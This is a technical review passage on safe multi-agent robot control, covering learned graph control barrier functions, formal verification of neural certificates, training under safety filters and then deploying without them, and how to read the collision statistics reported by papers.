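GCBF+ uses learned attention weights to set each neighbour's influence. In the experiments, these weights approached zero near distance R, although the loss did not require this. But they come from a softmax, whose outputs are always positive, so GCBF+ meets the two conditions only approximately. A designer could meet them exactly by multiplying each neighbour's contribution by a factor such as (1 − d²/R²)² for distances d below R, and by zero beyond that. Zhang and colleagues describe functions of this general form.

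GCBF+ also changes the training target. Qin and colleagues train the policy to stay close to a controller that ignores collisions, so the goal term conflicts with the safety terms. Zhang and colleagues first adjust that controller's actions with a central quadratic program that uses the current h, then train each local policy to imitate the result. To account for actuator limits, they label a state as safe only after simulating what follows for a limited time, so a fast agent about to crash doesn't count as safe.

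Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF+ with 8 agents and tested it with more than 1,000. In complex environments with nonlinear dynamics, its success rate was over 55%, compared with less than 10% for the first version. In crowded two-dimensional environments, its success rate was over 95%, compared with about 20% for the first version. These rates measure completed tasks, so a failure is not necessarily a collision.

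Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, build geometric symmetry into this approach. Rotating a whole scene by 90 degrees should rotate the safe action with it and leave h unchanged. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, whereas theirs has the symmetry by construction, so one training example stands for all its rotated copies. Their theorem resembles that of GCBF+ and assumes that only agents within sensing range affect safety, and that the range is large enough for a safe action to exist when an obstacle comes into view. Bousias and colleagues report better safety and task success than earlier methods, and state that guaranteeing one agent's safety requires its neighbours' cooperation.

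### Learning safety from future outcomes

Other methods use a longer horizon. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) introduces DGPPO, which obtains its barrier function by learning a value function, as reinforcement learning algorithms do. Let B(s) be the smallest safety margin that occurs if the team follows a fixed deterministic policy from state s. B cannot fall while the team follows that policy, just as the backup value of Xu and colleagues cannot fall during braking. B therefore meets the discrete barrier condition wherever B ≥ 0.

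DGPPO estimates B by running a deterministic copy of the current policy alongside the random version used for exploration. The argument requires the exact B, but the algorithm uses a network's estimate of it, and each update changes the policy that B describes.

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) addresses a weakness of Lagrange multipliers when the permitted violation is zero. The multiplier falls only when cost is below the budget, which is impossible with a budget of zero, so it can only rise or stay where it is. The paper's method, Def-MARL, replaces the multiplier with a limit z on the task cost. It looks for the smallest z for which some policy achieves

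max{worst constraint violation, task cost − z} ≤ 0.

Suppose one plan has a cost of 4 and stays 0.2 metres clear of the limit, while another has a cost of 2 but breaks the limit by 0.1 metres. With z = 2, the expression is 2 for the first plan and 0.1 for the second, so neither qualifies. With z = 4, the first plan reaches 0 and the second remains at 0.1. The method chooses the safe plan no matter how low the other plan's cost is.

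The paper proves that each agent can solve its own part of this problem, which allows decentralised execution. In simulation, Def-MARL had a safety rate similar to that of the most conservative method in the comparison and used the same settings in all environments. It also controlled real Crazyflies, which are small research drones.

Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, criticise GCBF+ for looking only one step ahead, which can lead agents into deadlocks or collisions in dense scenes. Their method, HJB-GNN, learns a value function V for reaching the goal as well as a barrier function, and combines them in the formula

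uᵢ = −½ R⁻¹gᵀ(∇V − λᵢ∇h).

In this formula, R is the matrix that weights control effort, and g describes how actions affect the state. The multiplier λᵢ is zero when the goal-seeking action already meets the barrier condition, and otherwise just large enough for the resulting action to meet it. Since λᵢ depends on the neighbours' actions, a local policy learns to imitate the formula.

The theorem guarantees safety and arrival at the goal, but it requires the exact optimal V, a valid h, and an agent whose action can always change h at more than some minimum rate. Wang, Shu and colleagues say that a generic network easily satisfies the last assumption, but the assumption can fail for a robot whose action sets its velocity. If the robot stands midway between two identical obstacles, a smooth h that is symmetric between them has zero gradient there.

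They measured safety more strictly than Qin and colleagues, as the share of agents that avoid every collision in a run. After training with 8 agents and 8 obstacles, HJB-GNN had higher safety rates than GCBF+ in tests with 256 and 1,024 agents, and the difference grew as they added obstacles. Eight real drones swapped places without colliding, although one computer on the ground ran all their policies.

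### How a team with a safety theorem can still collide

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* that their method consistently achieves zero violations, but they report a violation rate of 3.3%. MACPO, which has no barrier function, had a lower rate of 2.3%, though it covered fewer of the team's targets. MAPPO without safety constraints had a rate of 31.2%. The paper defines the violation rate as one minus the arrival rate, which would give 17.1% for its method, so it isn't clear what the 3.3% measures.

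Deng and colleagues train a graph network to imitate a quadratic program, then add the network's correction to each action without solving the program again. They write that minimising the barrier term in the loss ensures lasting safety. That would follow if the term were zero in every relevant state, but a small average isn't enough. If the barrier condition fails by 0.1 in one state out of 1,000 and holds in the rest, the average penalty is 0.0001. The agents can still crash in that state, and their dynamics may lead them there repeatedly.

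Qin and colleagues give the same explanation for their remaining failures: the conditions can hold on all training samples and fail on new ones. Several other gaps separate the theorems from the trained teams:

- **The start.** A test may begin with the agents in positions that look harmless but lie outside the certified set.
- **The time step.** The theorem for GCBF+ concerns continuous time, while training estimates dh/dt from one step to the next.
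- **Missing solutions.** When the quadratic program has no solution during training, Zhang and colleagues relax the barrier condition and penalise the violation, so the policy may imitate an unsafe action.
- **Local information.** The central program uses information that the local policy doesn't have.

The last gap can remain no matter how long training continues. Suppose agent A sees B approaching. In one scene, B has room to give way, and the program lets A drive at 1 m/s. In another, an agent that A cannot see blocks B, and the program limits A to 0.2 m/s. Both scenes look the same to A. If the two scenes are equally common, every speed from 0.2 to 1 m/s gives the same average imitation error, but any speed above 0.2 m/s is unsafe in the second scene.

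One remedy is to put a filter back at run time, and the alternative is to check the network itself. Zinage and colleagues use a filter, accepting that their learned certificate gives only a probabilistic guarantee. When an agent predicts that the learned policy will lead to a collision with a neighbour, it switches to a controller that solves an optimisation problem with a barrier condition. They treat the action as part of the state, so the safe set includes actuator limits. Safety then depends on the prediction and on the optimisation problem having a solution.

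### Searching for counterexamples

A checker looks for a state in which a condition fails. In counterexample-guided synthesis, it works in a loop with the training program:

1. Train the policy and the barrier function on the current data.
2. Search the whole region of interest for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the checker finds one, add it and similar states to the data and return to step 1.
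4. If the checker proves that there is none, stop.

Unlike ordinary testing, which stops when someone has run enough tests, this loop ends with the proof in step 4, though it may never reach that step. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) uses counterexample loops for learned controllers, with certificates that cover both staying safe and reaching a goal. The method can also chain several certificates, each with its own set of starting states. The chained certificates cover stages of one controller's task, not separate agents in a team.

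Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, apply the loop of learning and checking to teams. They start with 30,000 sampled state pairs, add 20 slightly altered copies of each counterexample, and allow up to 100 rounds. The check must cover the policy, the barrier function and a learned model of the dynamics together, because the condition depends on all three.

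To cover infinitely many states, a checker can pass whole ranges of inputs through the network, which is called bound propagation. Take a tiny barrier network with two hidden units,

h(d) = [d − 1]₊ − 0.5[d − 2]₊,

and suppose d lies between 2 and 4. The first unit lies between 1 and 3, and the second between 0 and 2. Combining the worst cases shows that h is at least 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. The true minimum is 1. The bound is loose because the first unit is smallest at d = 2 and the second is largest at d = 4, and d cannot be both.

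Splitting the range of d gives a tighter bound. The lower bound is 0.5 for d between 2 and 3, and 1 for d between 3 and 4, so h ≥ 0.5 over the whole range. This takes little computation with one input, but halving the range of each of 12 inputs creates 4,096 pieces. Verification programs choose their splits more carefully, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially in the worst case.

Networks built from ReLU units are linear on each of finitely many regions, so a program can in principle check them exactly, one region at a time. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) focuses on this class of networks.

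### From the checked model to the real team

Zhou and colleagues check a discrete-time model with learned dynamics and want a conclusion about the continuous-time system. They therefore require the barrier condition to hold with an extra margin of

½T(L_h L_x + L_dh)M + L_h ε.

T is the time step, M is the highest speed at which the state can change, and ε is the error of the learned dynamics. L_h, L_x and L_dh limit how sharply h, the dynamics and dh/dt, respectively, can change with the state. If T = 0.05, M = 1, L_h = L_x = 1, L_dh = 2 and ε = 0.02, the extra margin is 0.095. Without this margin, the checker could approve a condition that the real system violates.

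Zhou and colleagues set ε to the largest error found on a grid of states, but the error between grid points could be larger. A complete proof would also have to bound how much the error can change between grid points.

As printed, the conditions require h to be at least some positive constant in every state outside the unsafe set and negative in every state inside it. No continuous network can satisfy both requirements at the border of the unsafe set, so a workable check has to leave out a thin strip of states there.

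### Combining proofs over neighbours

Checking a whole team at once runs into the exponential growth again, so Zhou and colleagues use one barrier function per agent. They require

dhᵢ/dt ≥ −cᵢhᵢ + Σⱼ kᵢⱼhⱼ, with kᵢⱼ ≥ 0,

where the sum includes only current neighbours. If agent i reaches hᵢ = 0 while everyone else has hⱼ ≥ 0, the right-hand side is nonnegative, so hᵢ cannot fall further. The same holds for every agent, and the team stays in the certified set.

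Within the certified set, every hⱼ is nonnegative, so the extra terms make the condition stricter than dhᵢ/dt ≥ −cᵢhᵢ alone. Zhou and colleagues present these terms as a way to account for cooperation, but it is in their conditions for reaching the goal that cooperation gives an agent more freedom. Similar terms there allow an agent to fall behind for a while because of a neighbour.

They split the check into one query per agent, each encoding only that agent's controller. Because hᵢ also changes when the neighbours move, a query is complete only if it covers every move they could make. hᵢ can also jump when a neighbour enters or leaves sensing range, and their definition of the barrier function has no counterpart to the two GCBF+ conditions at the sensing radius. This could matter in their own test, where robots sense each other within 2 metres and the target formation places two pairs exactly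 2 metres apart, so a small movement can add or remove a neighbour.

Anand, Lavaei and Zamani (2021), in *Compositional Synthesis of Control Barrier Certificates for Networks of Stochastic Systems*, instead build a certificate for the network by summing local functions, one for each subsystem. Each function is large in dangerous states and may rise because of what neighbouring subsystems do. A condition on the whole network ensures that the other functions compensate for such rises. For example, one function may rise by 2 if a neighbour's function falls by at least 2 at the same time. The subsystems can use ADMM, an optimisation method, to compute their functions separately and adjust them until the network condition holds.

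The guarantee is probabilistic because the dynamics are random. In the simplest case, the expected sum never rises. If the sum is also never negative, starts at 0.02 and is at least 1 in every dangerous state, the probability of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most 2%. The proof uses the pattern of connections between subsystems. This pattern can change as a team moves, so the network condition would have to hold for every pattern that can occur.

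### Certificates from samples

When a full check takes too much computation, random samples can support a weaker claim. Suppose an engineer freezes all the networks after training and runs the team n times from independently drawn starting conditions. If the probability of a violation per run were ε or more, the chance of seeing no violation would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. About 3,000 runs without a violation therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below 0.1%. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% requires about 13,800 such runs.

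This calculation covers the closed loop because the samples are runs of the finished team. It does not cover other team sizes, maps or starting conditions. It also fails if the engineer trains the networks on the same runs, since the networks can adapt to them. The bound of Qin and colleagues still holds in that case because it accounts for how flexible the networks are, which also makes it much more complicated.

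Sampling single states instead of whole runs gives a much weaker result. If the barrier condition holds in 99.9% of randomly drawn states, a run of 1,000 steps may still pass through a state where the condition fails, and the dynamics may even lead most runs to such a state.

Checking a condition at sampled states can prove that it holds everywhere if the samples are dense enough. Suppose the condition holds with a margin of 0.01 at every sample, and its value never changes by more than the largest change in any state variable. Then it holds everywhere if each state has a sample within 0.01 of it in every variable. For a single drone with eight variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, this takes 50⁸ samples, or about 39 trillion. Including neighbouring drones' variables in the state multiplies that number further.

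### Teams of four and teams of a thousand

The teams in demonstrations are much larger than those in the formal checks of Zhou and colleagues.

| Source | Largest team | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 1,024 simulated drones | Drones kept their distance about 99.5% of the time |
| Zhang and colleagues | More than 1,000 simulated agents | Higher measured safety than earlier methods |
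| Zinage and colleagues | 1,000 simulated agents | Simulations, with an optimisation-based controller as a fallback |
| Wang, Shu and colleagues | 1,024 simulated agents | More agents without any collision than under GCBF+ |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4 robots, or 4 vehicles in a line | Check of the learned conditions over a whole region of states |

Zhou and colleagues propose to close this gap by transferring certificates from small teams to large ones. Their theorem requires a map that matches each agent in the new team to a different agent in the checked team, with the same dynamics and neighbours. No such map exists if the new team is larger, so the theorem as stated transfers certificates only to teams of the same size or smaller. Guaranteeing safety in a larger team would require matching several of its agents to the same checked agent, and every neighbourhood that could arise would have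 to correspond to one the checker had covered.

The GCBF+ theorem suggests that, if all agents use the same networks, checking one agent with every possible arrangement of neighbours would cover teams of any size. But the agent's condition depends on its neighbours' actions, which depend on their own neighbours. If each agent has up to six neighbours, as many as 37 agents can affect one condition. If each has a position and a velocity in the plane, the check has up to 148 state variables, compared with 12 for the four robots of Zhou and colleagues.

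## Training under a filter and deploying without it

A safety filter can prevent every collision while a team of agents is training, but the agents may still crash once it is removed. A central filter needs a computer and radio links, and a team may lack either outside the laboratory. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to train policies under a filter and then deploy them without it, while others argue that the filter should stay.

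### What a filter hides from the learner

The robot on the track is two metres from the wall, with a speed cap of 1 m/s. Whether its policy proposes 1.2, 2 or 3 m/s, the filter sends 1 m/s to the motors. The robot ends up in the same place with the same reward, so nothing in its experience distinguishes a slightly fast proposal from a reckless one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing.

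Most algorithms for continuous actions are actor-critic methods, which move the policy towards actions to which a critic assigns high values. Markgraf and colleagues prove that an exact critic gives every proposal the value of the safe action that the filter turns it into. All proposals between 1 and 3 m/s then have the same value, so training does not push the policy to slow down. They add that an inexact critic may ease the problem, but its errors can also favour unsafe proposals. In one test by Gadipudi and colleagues, three agents trained under a central filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard actor-critic algorithm, collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed.

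In a team, a central filter can reward aggressive proposals. Suppose the two robots on the line have h = 0.5, a gain of 1 and a top speed of 2 m/s, and the right robot proposes −0.5 m/s. If the left robot proposes +1 m/s, the filter gives it +0.5 m/s and makes the right robot stand still. If the left robot proposes +2 m/s, the filter gives it +1 m/s and makes the right robot back away at 0.5 m/s. When each robot is rewarded for its own progress, the left robot therefore learns to propose high speeds towards the right robot, which no longer gives way once the filter is removed.

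The filter also keeps near-collisions out of the training data. As long as a policy's own actions meet every barrier condition, the team follows the same path with or without the filter. Without the filter, the first action that breaks a condition can take the team into states it never saw in training, where it has not learned how to recover.

### Keeping the filter for good

According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), aliasing does no lasting harm if the same filter stays in place at deployment. The theorem assumes a perfect (least restrictive) filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set.

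Under this assumption, the best policy in the filtered environment achieves the same reward as the best safe policy. A perfect filter never changes a safe policy's actions, so the best safe policy gets its usual reward in the filtered environment. No other policy can get more there, because its executed actions are also safe. In tests with a simulated car, Oh and colleagues used a filter that checked before each step that the car could still stop. There were no violations over five seeds, and the final rewards matched or exceeded those of two algorithms without a filter.

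Teams rarely have a perfect filter. Computing the largest safe set is impractical even for two cars, and responsibility shares rule out joint actions that a perfect filter would allow. The theorem doesn't quantify how much reward a team loses when its filter is imperfect.

A permanent filter can also disturb a controller that works well alone. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, list limit cycles, unbounded trajectories and unwanted resting points among the possible effects. For linear systems, tuning the controller and the filter together removed stable unwanted resting points in their obstacle-avoidance tests. In reinforcement learning, a policy can similarly learn to account for the filter if it is present in training. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared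 several ways of including the filter in training, both in simulation and on a Crazyflie drone. The policies in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) learn to avoid unnecessary corrections because they experience the consequences of each one.

In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) keep barrier conditions in both training and decentralised deployment. One policy chooses a skill for each agent, and a second carries out the skill subject to the agent's barrier conditions. The researchers claim guaranteed safety in both phases, assuming every condition already holds when an agent first has to meet it. In simulated road networks, they report success and safety rates of at least 95%. The guarantee would imply a safety rate of 100%, so any shortfall must come from cases outside its assumptions.

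### Making unsafe proposals costly

Penalising each correction restores the information that the filter hides. The usual version subtracts w‖u − u_safe‖² from the reward, where u is the proposal, u_safe the executed action and w a chosen weight. With w = 0.5, the robot on the track loses 2 points for proposing 3 m/s and 0.125 for proposing 1.5 m/s, so the critic again assigns higher values to slower proposals. Its values also include penalties for later corrections, which teaches the policy to avoid situations where the filter will soon have to act.

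The penalty weight is hard to choose. Markgraf and colleagues tried four values on four single-agent tasks. With one common algorithm, penalties clearly improved performance in balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, but slightly reduced it in a navigation task, where the shortest safe route runs close to obstacles.

Another option is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it during training. But changing the robot's proposal from 3 to 2.9 m/s doesn't change the filter's output, so this gradient is zero as well. In the more complex tasks, some training runs with deterministic policies failed to converge. Adding a loss for unsafe proposals fixed this, and the better of two such losses always did at least as well as the reward penalty. However, training took 3 to 12 times as long.

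CBF-RL, the method of Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combines a training filter with an extra reward of

min(∇h·u + αh, 0) + exp(−‖u − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

The first term is negative when the proposal breaks the barrier condition. The rest is a penalty of at most 1 for the distance between the proposal and the filtered action. With σ = 0.5 and before weighting, the robot on the track loses about 3 points for proposing 3 m/s and about 0.35 for proposing 1.2 m/s.

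Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately on a single simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Deployed with the filter | Deployed without it |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

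A robot trained with only the filter did worse without it than a robot that had never had one. Almost all the improvement in unfiltered deployment came from the reward, while the filter mainly made training safe. When random disturbances affected the robot's motion, training with both had a clearer advantage over training with the reward alone, with success rates of 91.7% and 87.6%.

Yang and colleagues also used CBF-RL on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Without a run-time filter, it avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed steps 30 cm high. But the simulated robot failed in 7.3% of environments. Xu and colleagues' barrier-based reward also reduced car collisions but did not eliminate them.

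### Copying the filter near collisions

Gadipudi and colleagues train a team under the central filter described earlier, then deploy a separate policy on each agent with no filter and no communication. They address action aliasing by learning only from executed actions, and the missing data by asking the filter what it would do in constructed near-collision states. Training proceeds as follows:

1. **Collect.** The agents propose actions, the central filter corrects them, and the program stores what the team executed and what happened next.
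2. **Evaluate.** A critic learns the value of the executed actions. A second network, V, learns the value of each situation, leaning towards the better actions executed there.
3. **Imitate good actions.** The policy copies executed actions, giving exponentially more weight to those worth more than V.
4. **Imitate the filter.** The program constructs 256 joint states per update. In each, a simple goal-seeking controller proposes a joint action and the central filter corrects it. The policy learns to produce each agent's part of the result from that agent's own observation.

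Steps 2 and 3 use implicit Q-learning (IQL), which weights the error in V by 0.7 when V is too low and by 0.3 when it is too high. If half the executed actions in some situation are worth 0 and half are worth 10, V settles at 7 instead of the mean of 5. IQL can therefore favour the better actions while evaluating the critic only on executed ones. A method that evaluated the policy's own next actions would have to filter each of them first, which here would mean solving 8,192 quadratic programs per environment step, or about 3 seconds of computation.

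Gadipudi and colleagues call step 4 off-support safety-filter distillation. In 40% of the constructed states, agents are within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or each other and heading towards it. Another 30% come directly from the stored data, and the remaining 30% are stored states with random changes to the positions. No robot enters the constructed states, so training under the filter stays collision-free.

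In the local-sensing version, agents that set their velocity detect others within 2.5 metres, and agents that set their acceleration detect others within 3 metres. For each neighbour or obstacle, an agent's policy receives the value of the barrier function and the direction in which that value increases. An attention layer combines any number of these inputs, so the same network can run in larger teams.

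### How far an error can lower the barrier

A policy that imitates the filter will sometimes miss the barrier condition by a little. Suppose it misses by at most ν at every step, meaning that dh/dt ≥ −αh − ν. For robots that set their own velocity, which control theorists call single-integrator motion, the central filter's inequality for a step of length Δt then gains one extra term:

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)h − Δt·ν.

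If h is at least −ν/α now and αΔt is between 0 and 1, then

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)(−ν/α) − Δt·ν = −ν/α + Δt·ν − Δt·ν = −ν/α.

If a team starts with h ≥ 0, h never falls below −ν/α, however long the team runs. The policy's errors don't accumulate because the barrier condition requires h to increase whenever it is negative. At h = −ν/α, the required rate of increase is ν, which cancels the policy's error.

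With ν = 0.1 m/s and α = 2 per second, h can fall to −5 cm, so a safety margin of more than 5 cm prevents a collision. In the experiments, α is 3 per second and the margins are 20 cm between robots and 7.5 cm around obstacles. The policy can therefore violate a pair condition by almost 0.6 m/s without a collision, but an obstacle condition by less than 0.225 m/s.

As with GCBF+, local policies can't copy the central filter exactly, because its correction for one agent depends on what the other proposes. Safety doesn't require an exact copy, though. Gadipudi and colleagues split each pair condition into equal responsibility shares and prove that no two agents collide if each always falls short of its share by less than half the pair's allowance, here 0.3 m/s.

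### From training loss to collision probability

The bound is useful only if ν stays small in every state the team visits, but training doesn't prove that it does. Training measures how far the policy's joint action is from the filter's output in the constructed states. If this distance is e and the filter's output meets all the conditions, the policy violates an obstacle condition by at most e and a pair condition by at most √2·e. A small imitation loss therefore means ν is small on average in the constructed states.

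Extending this to deployment requires a coverage assumption, that the team never visits any set of states more than C times as often as the construction samples it. For a constraint with margin ρ, the probability of a collision at any given step is then at most

C·E[ν²]/(αρ)²,

where E[ν²] is the average of ν² over the constructed states.

This bound is currently weak. For a local policy with five velocity-controlled agents, Gadipudi and colleagues measured a root-mean-square ν of 0.05 m/s. With C = 1 and the obstacle margin, the bound is 4.9% per step. An episode can last 1,000 steps, and the bound summed over that many steps is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. To limit the risk from one such constraint to 1% per episode, the root-mean-square ν would have to be about 0.0007 m/s, some seventy times smaller than the measured value.

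The constant C also depends on where the deployed policies take the team. Gadipudi and colleagues estimated the equivalent ratio for ν² from unfiltered test runs of velocity-controlled agents in the training scenes. The ratio was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls but reached 8 for pairs of agents. It could be much higher in a different building or with a larger team.

The simple −ν/α bound does not apply to agents that control their acceleration (double-integrator motion). Gadipudi and colleagues prove a more complicated bound for these agents, but the error from the finite time step can take up nearly the whole 10 cm obstacle margin, so they assess safety by experiment.

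In a check on 75 trained policies, all of the inequalities held. Each of the 724 collisions that velocity-controlled agents had with each other or their surroundings followed errors large enough to use up the margin. The theorem implies this, so the check mainly confirms that the code matches the mathematics. A more informative result is that policies with lower imitation loss tended to have fewer collisions, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the 21 velocity-controlled policies.

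### Tests without the filter

In the main tests, agents with a radius of 15 cm started on a circle in a 10-by-10-metre arena and had to cross to the opposite side through obstacles in the middle. Each setting had 300 episodes over three training seeds. For teams of three, the table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision after the filter was removed.

| Obstacles | Agents control | Distilled, local sensing | Distilled, full observation | CBF-RL, local sensing | CBF-RL, full observation |
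|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Velocity | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | Acceleration | 0 | 0.3 | 22.7 | 23.7 |
| 4 | Velocity | 0 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 20.7 |
| 4 | Acceleration | 0 | 8.3 | 44.0 | 67.3 |

With local sensing, the distilled policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. A third of these episodes had only one agent. The other 1,200 tested whether agents avoid each other, all in scenes like those used in training. With four obstacles, 95.4% of the velocity-controlled agents and 93.4% of the acceleration-controlled agents reached their goals. In the separate check of the inequalities, a local policy for five velocity-controlled agents and four obstacles had collisions in 0.7% of episodes.

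Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer than full observation. However, of the two versions in the table, only the local one has an attention layer. With an unlimited sensing radius, the attention network also had no collisions in the setting with three acceleration-controlled agents and four obstacles. The network is therefore a more likely explanation for the difference in safety than the restricted view.

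With four obstacles, CBF-RL reached between 0% and 12.4% of goals, and restoring its filter hardly helped. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that its reward penalises approaching any constraint, and that every route through a crowded crossing approaches one. They had to adapt the method from one agent to a team, and they chose the reward's weight from three values using a single seed. The results show that this version transfers badly to teams, but a different barrier reward might do better.

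An ablation study tested which part of the method prevents collisions by removing one component at a time. The next table gives the percentage of episodes with collisions for agents that control their acceleration and were trained in teams of three with local sensing.

| Training method | 3 agents, 4 obstacles | 16 agents, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAC under the filter | 98.3 | 100 |
| IQL on executed actions | 8.0 | 100 |
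| Imitation of the filter only | 0 | 2.0 |
| SAC and imitation | 0 | 13.0 |
| IQL and imitation (the full method) | 0 | 7.0 |

Learning from executed actions removed most of the collisions in the training scenes, but it didn't prepare the agents for more crowded ones. Imitating the filter improved safety far more, and imitation alone had the lowest collision rate with 16 agents. Adding the reward-driven part raised the share of agents reaching their goals in the 16-agent scenes from 92.6% to 99.6%. Reducing the weight on imitation from 50 to 10 raised this share in the training scenes from 93.4% to 97.9% without causing any collisions there, but collisions with 16 agents rose from 7% to 36%, so a designer who tested only the training scenes would have chosen the more dangerous setting.

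### Larger teams and real drones

Gadipudi and colleagues took policies trained with three acceleration-controlled agents and ran them in teams of up to twenty without retraining. No team of up to eight agents collided, whether the agents crossed a circle or had random starts and goals. With random starts and goals, the collision rate stayed below 1% for up to sixteen agents and reached 3.3% at twenty. In the circle, collisions occurred only with more than twelve agents, and most involved obstacles.

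Each agent's policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per step at every team size. The joint filter takes 0.3 milliseconds per step with three agents and 16.9 milliseconds with twenty. Deploying without the filter therefore reduces computation time mainly for larger teams, though even a small team benefits from not having to send its states to a central computer.

The method also worked on real Crazyflie quadrotors, with three or five drones flying at a fixed height among stacks of buckets. In 17 of 18 flights, including both flights with five drones, every drone reached its goal without contact. Three of those 17 flights used virtual obstacles. Motion capture supplied the positions, and a laptop ran each drone's policy using only that drone's observation. In the remaining flight, two of the three drones touched in a narrow opening in a row of obstacles. The drones had followed their commands accurately,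 so the policy's commands caused the contact.

Robots deployed without the central filter could still each run a local one. The local policies already receive each neighbour's barrier value and direction, which is all that a velocity-controlled robot needs to enforce its responsibility share by correcting its own action with a small quadratic program. This would restore the every-step guarantee that distillation gives up, provided that all the robots ran the filter and sensed each other correctly. They would still face the extra caution and deadlocks that separate filters cause. The case for deploying without any filter is stronger for machines like the humanoid, for which Yang and colleagues cite noisy state estimates and limited on-board computing as obstacles to a run-time filter.

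## Testing a team and judging a claim of certified safety

A safety rate of 99% can mean that an agent keeps its distance 99% of the time, that 99% of agents get through a run without a violation, or that 99% of runs have no violation at all. Papers on multi-agent teams use all three meanings, so their figures often can't be compared directly. Even with a rate of 100%, the strength of the evidence depends on how many tests were run and whether they could have exposed a false assumption in the proof.

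### From an agent's safety rate to the team's

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) measures safety as the share of agents that stay safe throughout a run. An operator usually cares about the share of runs in which every agent stays safe, which can be far lower. If each of N agents stays safe with probability p and failures are independent, the whole team stays safe with probability pᴺ. At 99% per agent, a team of 5 stays safe in 95% of runs, a team of 20 in 82%, and a team of 100 in 37%. For the team of 100 to stay safe in 99% of runs, each agent would have to stay safe in 99.99% of them.

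However, the agents' failures are probably not independent, because a collision between two agents makes both fail. If each of 100 agents avoids failure in 99% of runs, an average of one agent fails per run. If every failure comes from a collision between two agents, there is an average of half a collision per run. If these collisions are also rare and independent of each other, about 61% of runs have none.

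The team's safety rate depends on how failures are spread across runs. If all 100 agents collide in one run out of every 100, the rate per agent and the team's rate are both 99%. If exactly one agent hits a wall in every run, the rate per agent is still 99%, but no run is safe. A rate per agent of p therefore only shows that the rate for a team of N agents lies between max(0, 1 − N(1 − p)) and p.

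Choi, So and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, used the learned barrier method DGPPO to train drones to carry a payload together on cables. In simulated tests with five drones, 76.2% of the drones met all their safety constraints for the whole run. Based on that figure alone, the share of runs in which all five drones stayed safe could be anything from zero to 76.2%. It would be 26% if the drones failed independently, but a single payload strike counts as a failure for all five, because each drone's constraints include the payload's distance from obstacles. A drone can also fail without hitting anything, by straying too far from its place around the payload.

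Some safety requirements have no natural violation rate per agent. For example, the test tasks in *SafeDiSTL* include keeping a communication network connected, and when the network breaks, the whole team fails. The paper reports a safe success rate, the percentage of episodes in which the team both completes its task and satisfies the constraint, so a team can't score well by standing still.

### What a clean test record shows

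If a team completes n independent test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n. The same method applies to the sampled runs used to check learned certificates. The distilled policies of Gadipudi and colleagues had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, which gives a limit of about 0.17% per episode. A team that had collisions at that rate and ran 200 episodes a day would have one about every three days.

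This calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and alike, but they covered six settings. The 1,200 episodes with three agents give an upper limit of 0.25% on the collision rate, and the 300 episodes in any one setting give a limit of 1%. Each set of 300 was also split among three separately trained policies, so someone who wants to deploy one of these policies has 100 relevant episodes per setting, which only show that the collision rate is below about 3%.

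The limit also applies only to the tested conditions. Under the same policies from Gadipudi and colleagues, teams of five velocity-controlled agents had collisions in 0.7% of episodes and teams of sixteen had them in 16.3%, even though the larger teams faced fewer obstacles.

Tests on real machines are usually much shorter. One contact in 18 drone flights gives an upper limit of 24% on the contact rate per flight, even if all the flights are treated as alike. The two flights with five drones both went well, but alone they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

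Near misses show how close drones came to colliding, which a collision count does not. In the 17 flights without contact, the smallest distance between two drones' centres was 18 cm. Their propellers touch at 13 cm, so the closest pair had about 5 cm to spare.

These limits do not matter where a valid proof applies, because the proof covers every run that meets its assumptions. The purpose of testing is then to find errors in the program or cases where the assumptions are false.

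### Testing the program and testing the model

The simulator used to test the Backup-Horizon CBF moved the cars using the same equations as the proof, so those tests checked the program but not whether the model matches real cars. The comparison with recorded traffic has the same limit, because the recordings supplied only arrival times, speeds and routes.

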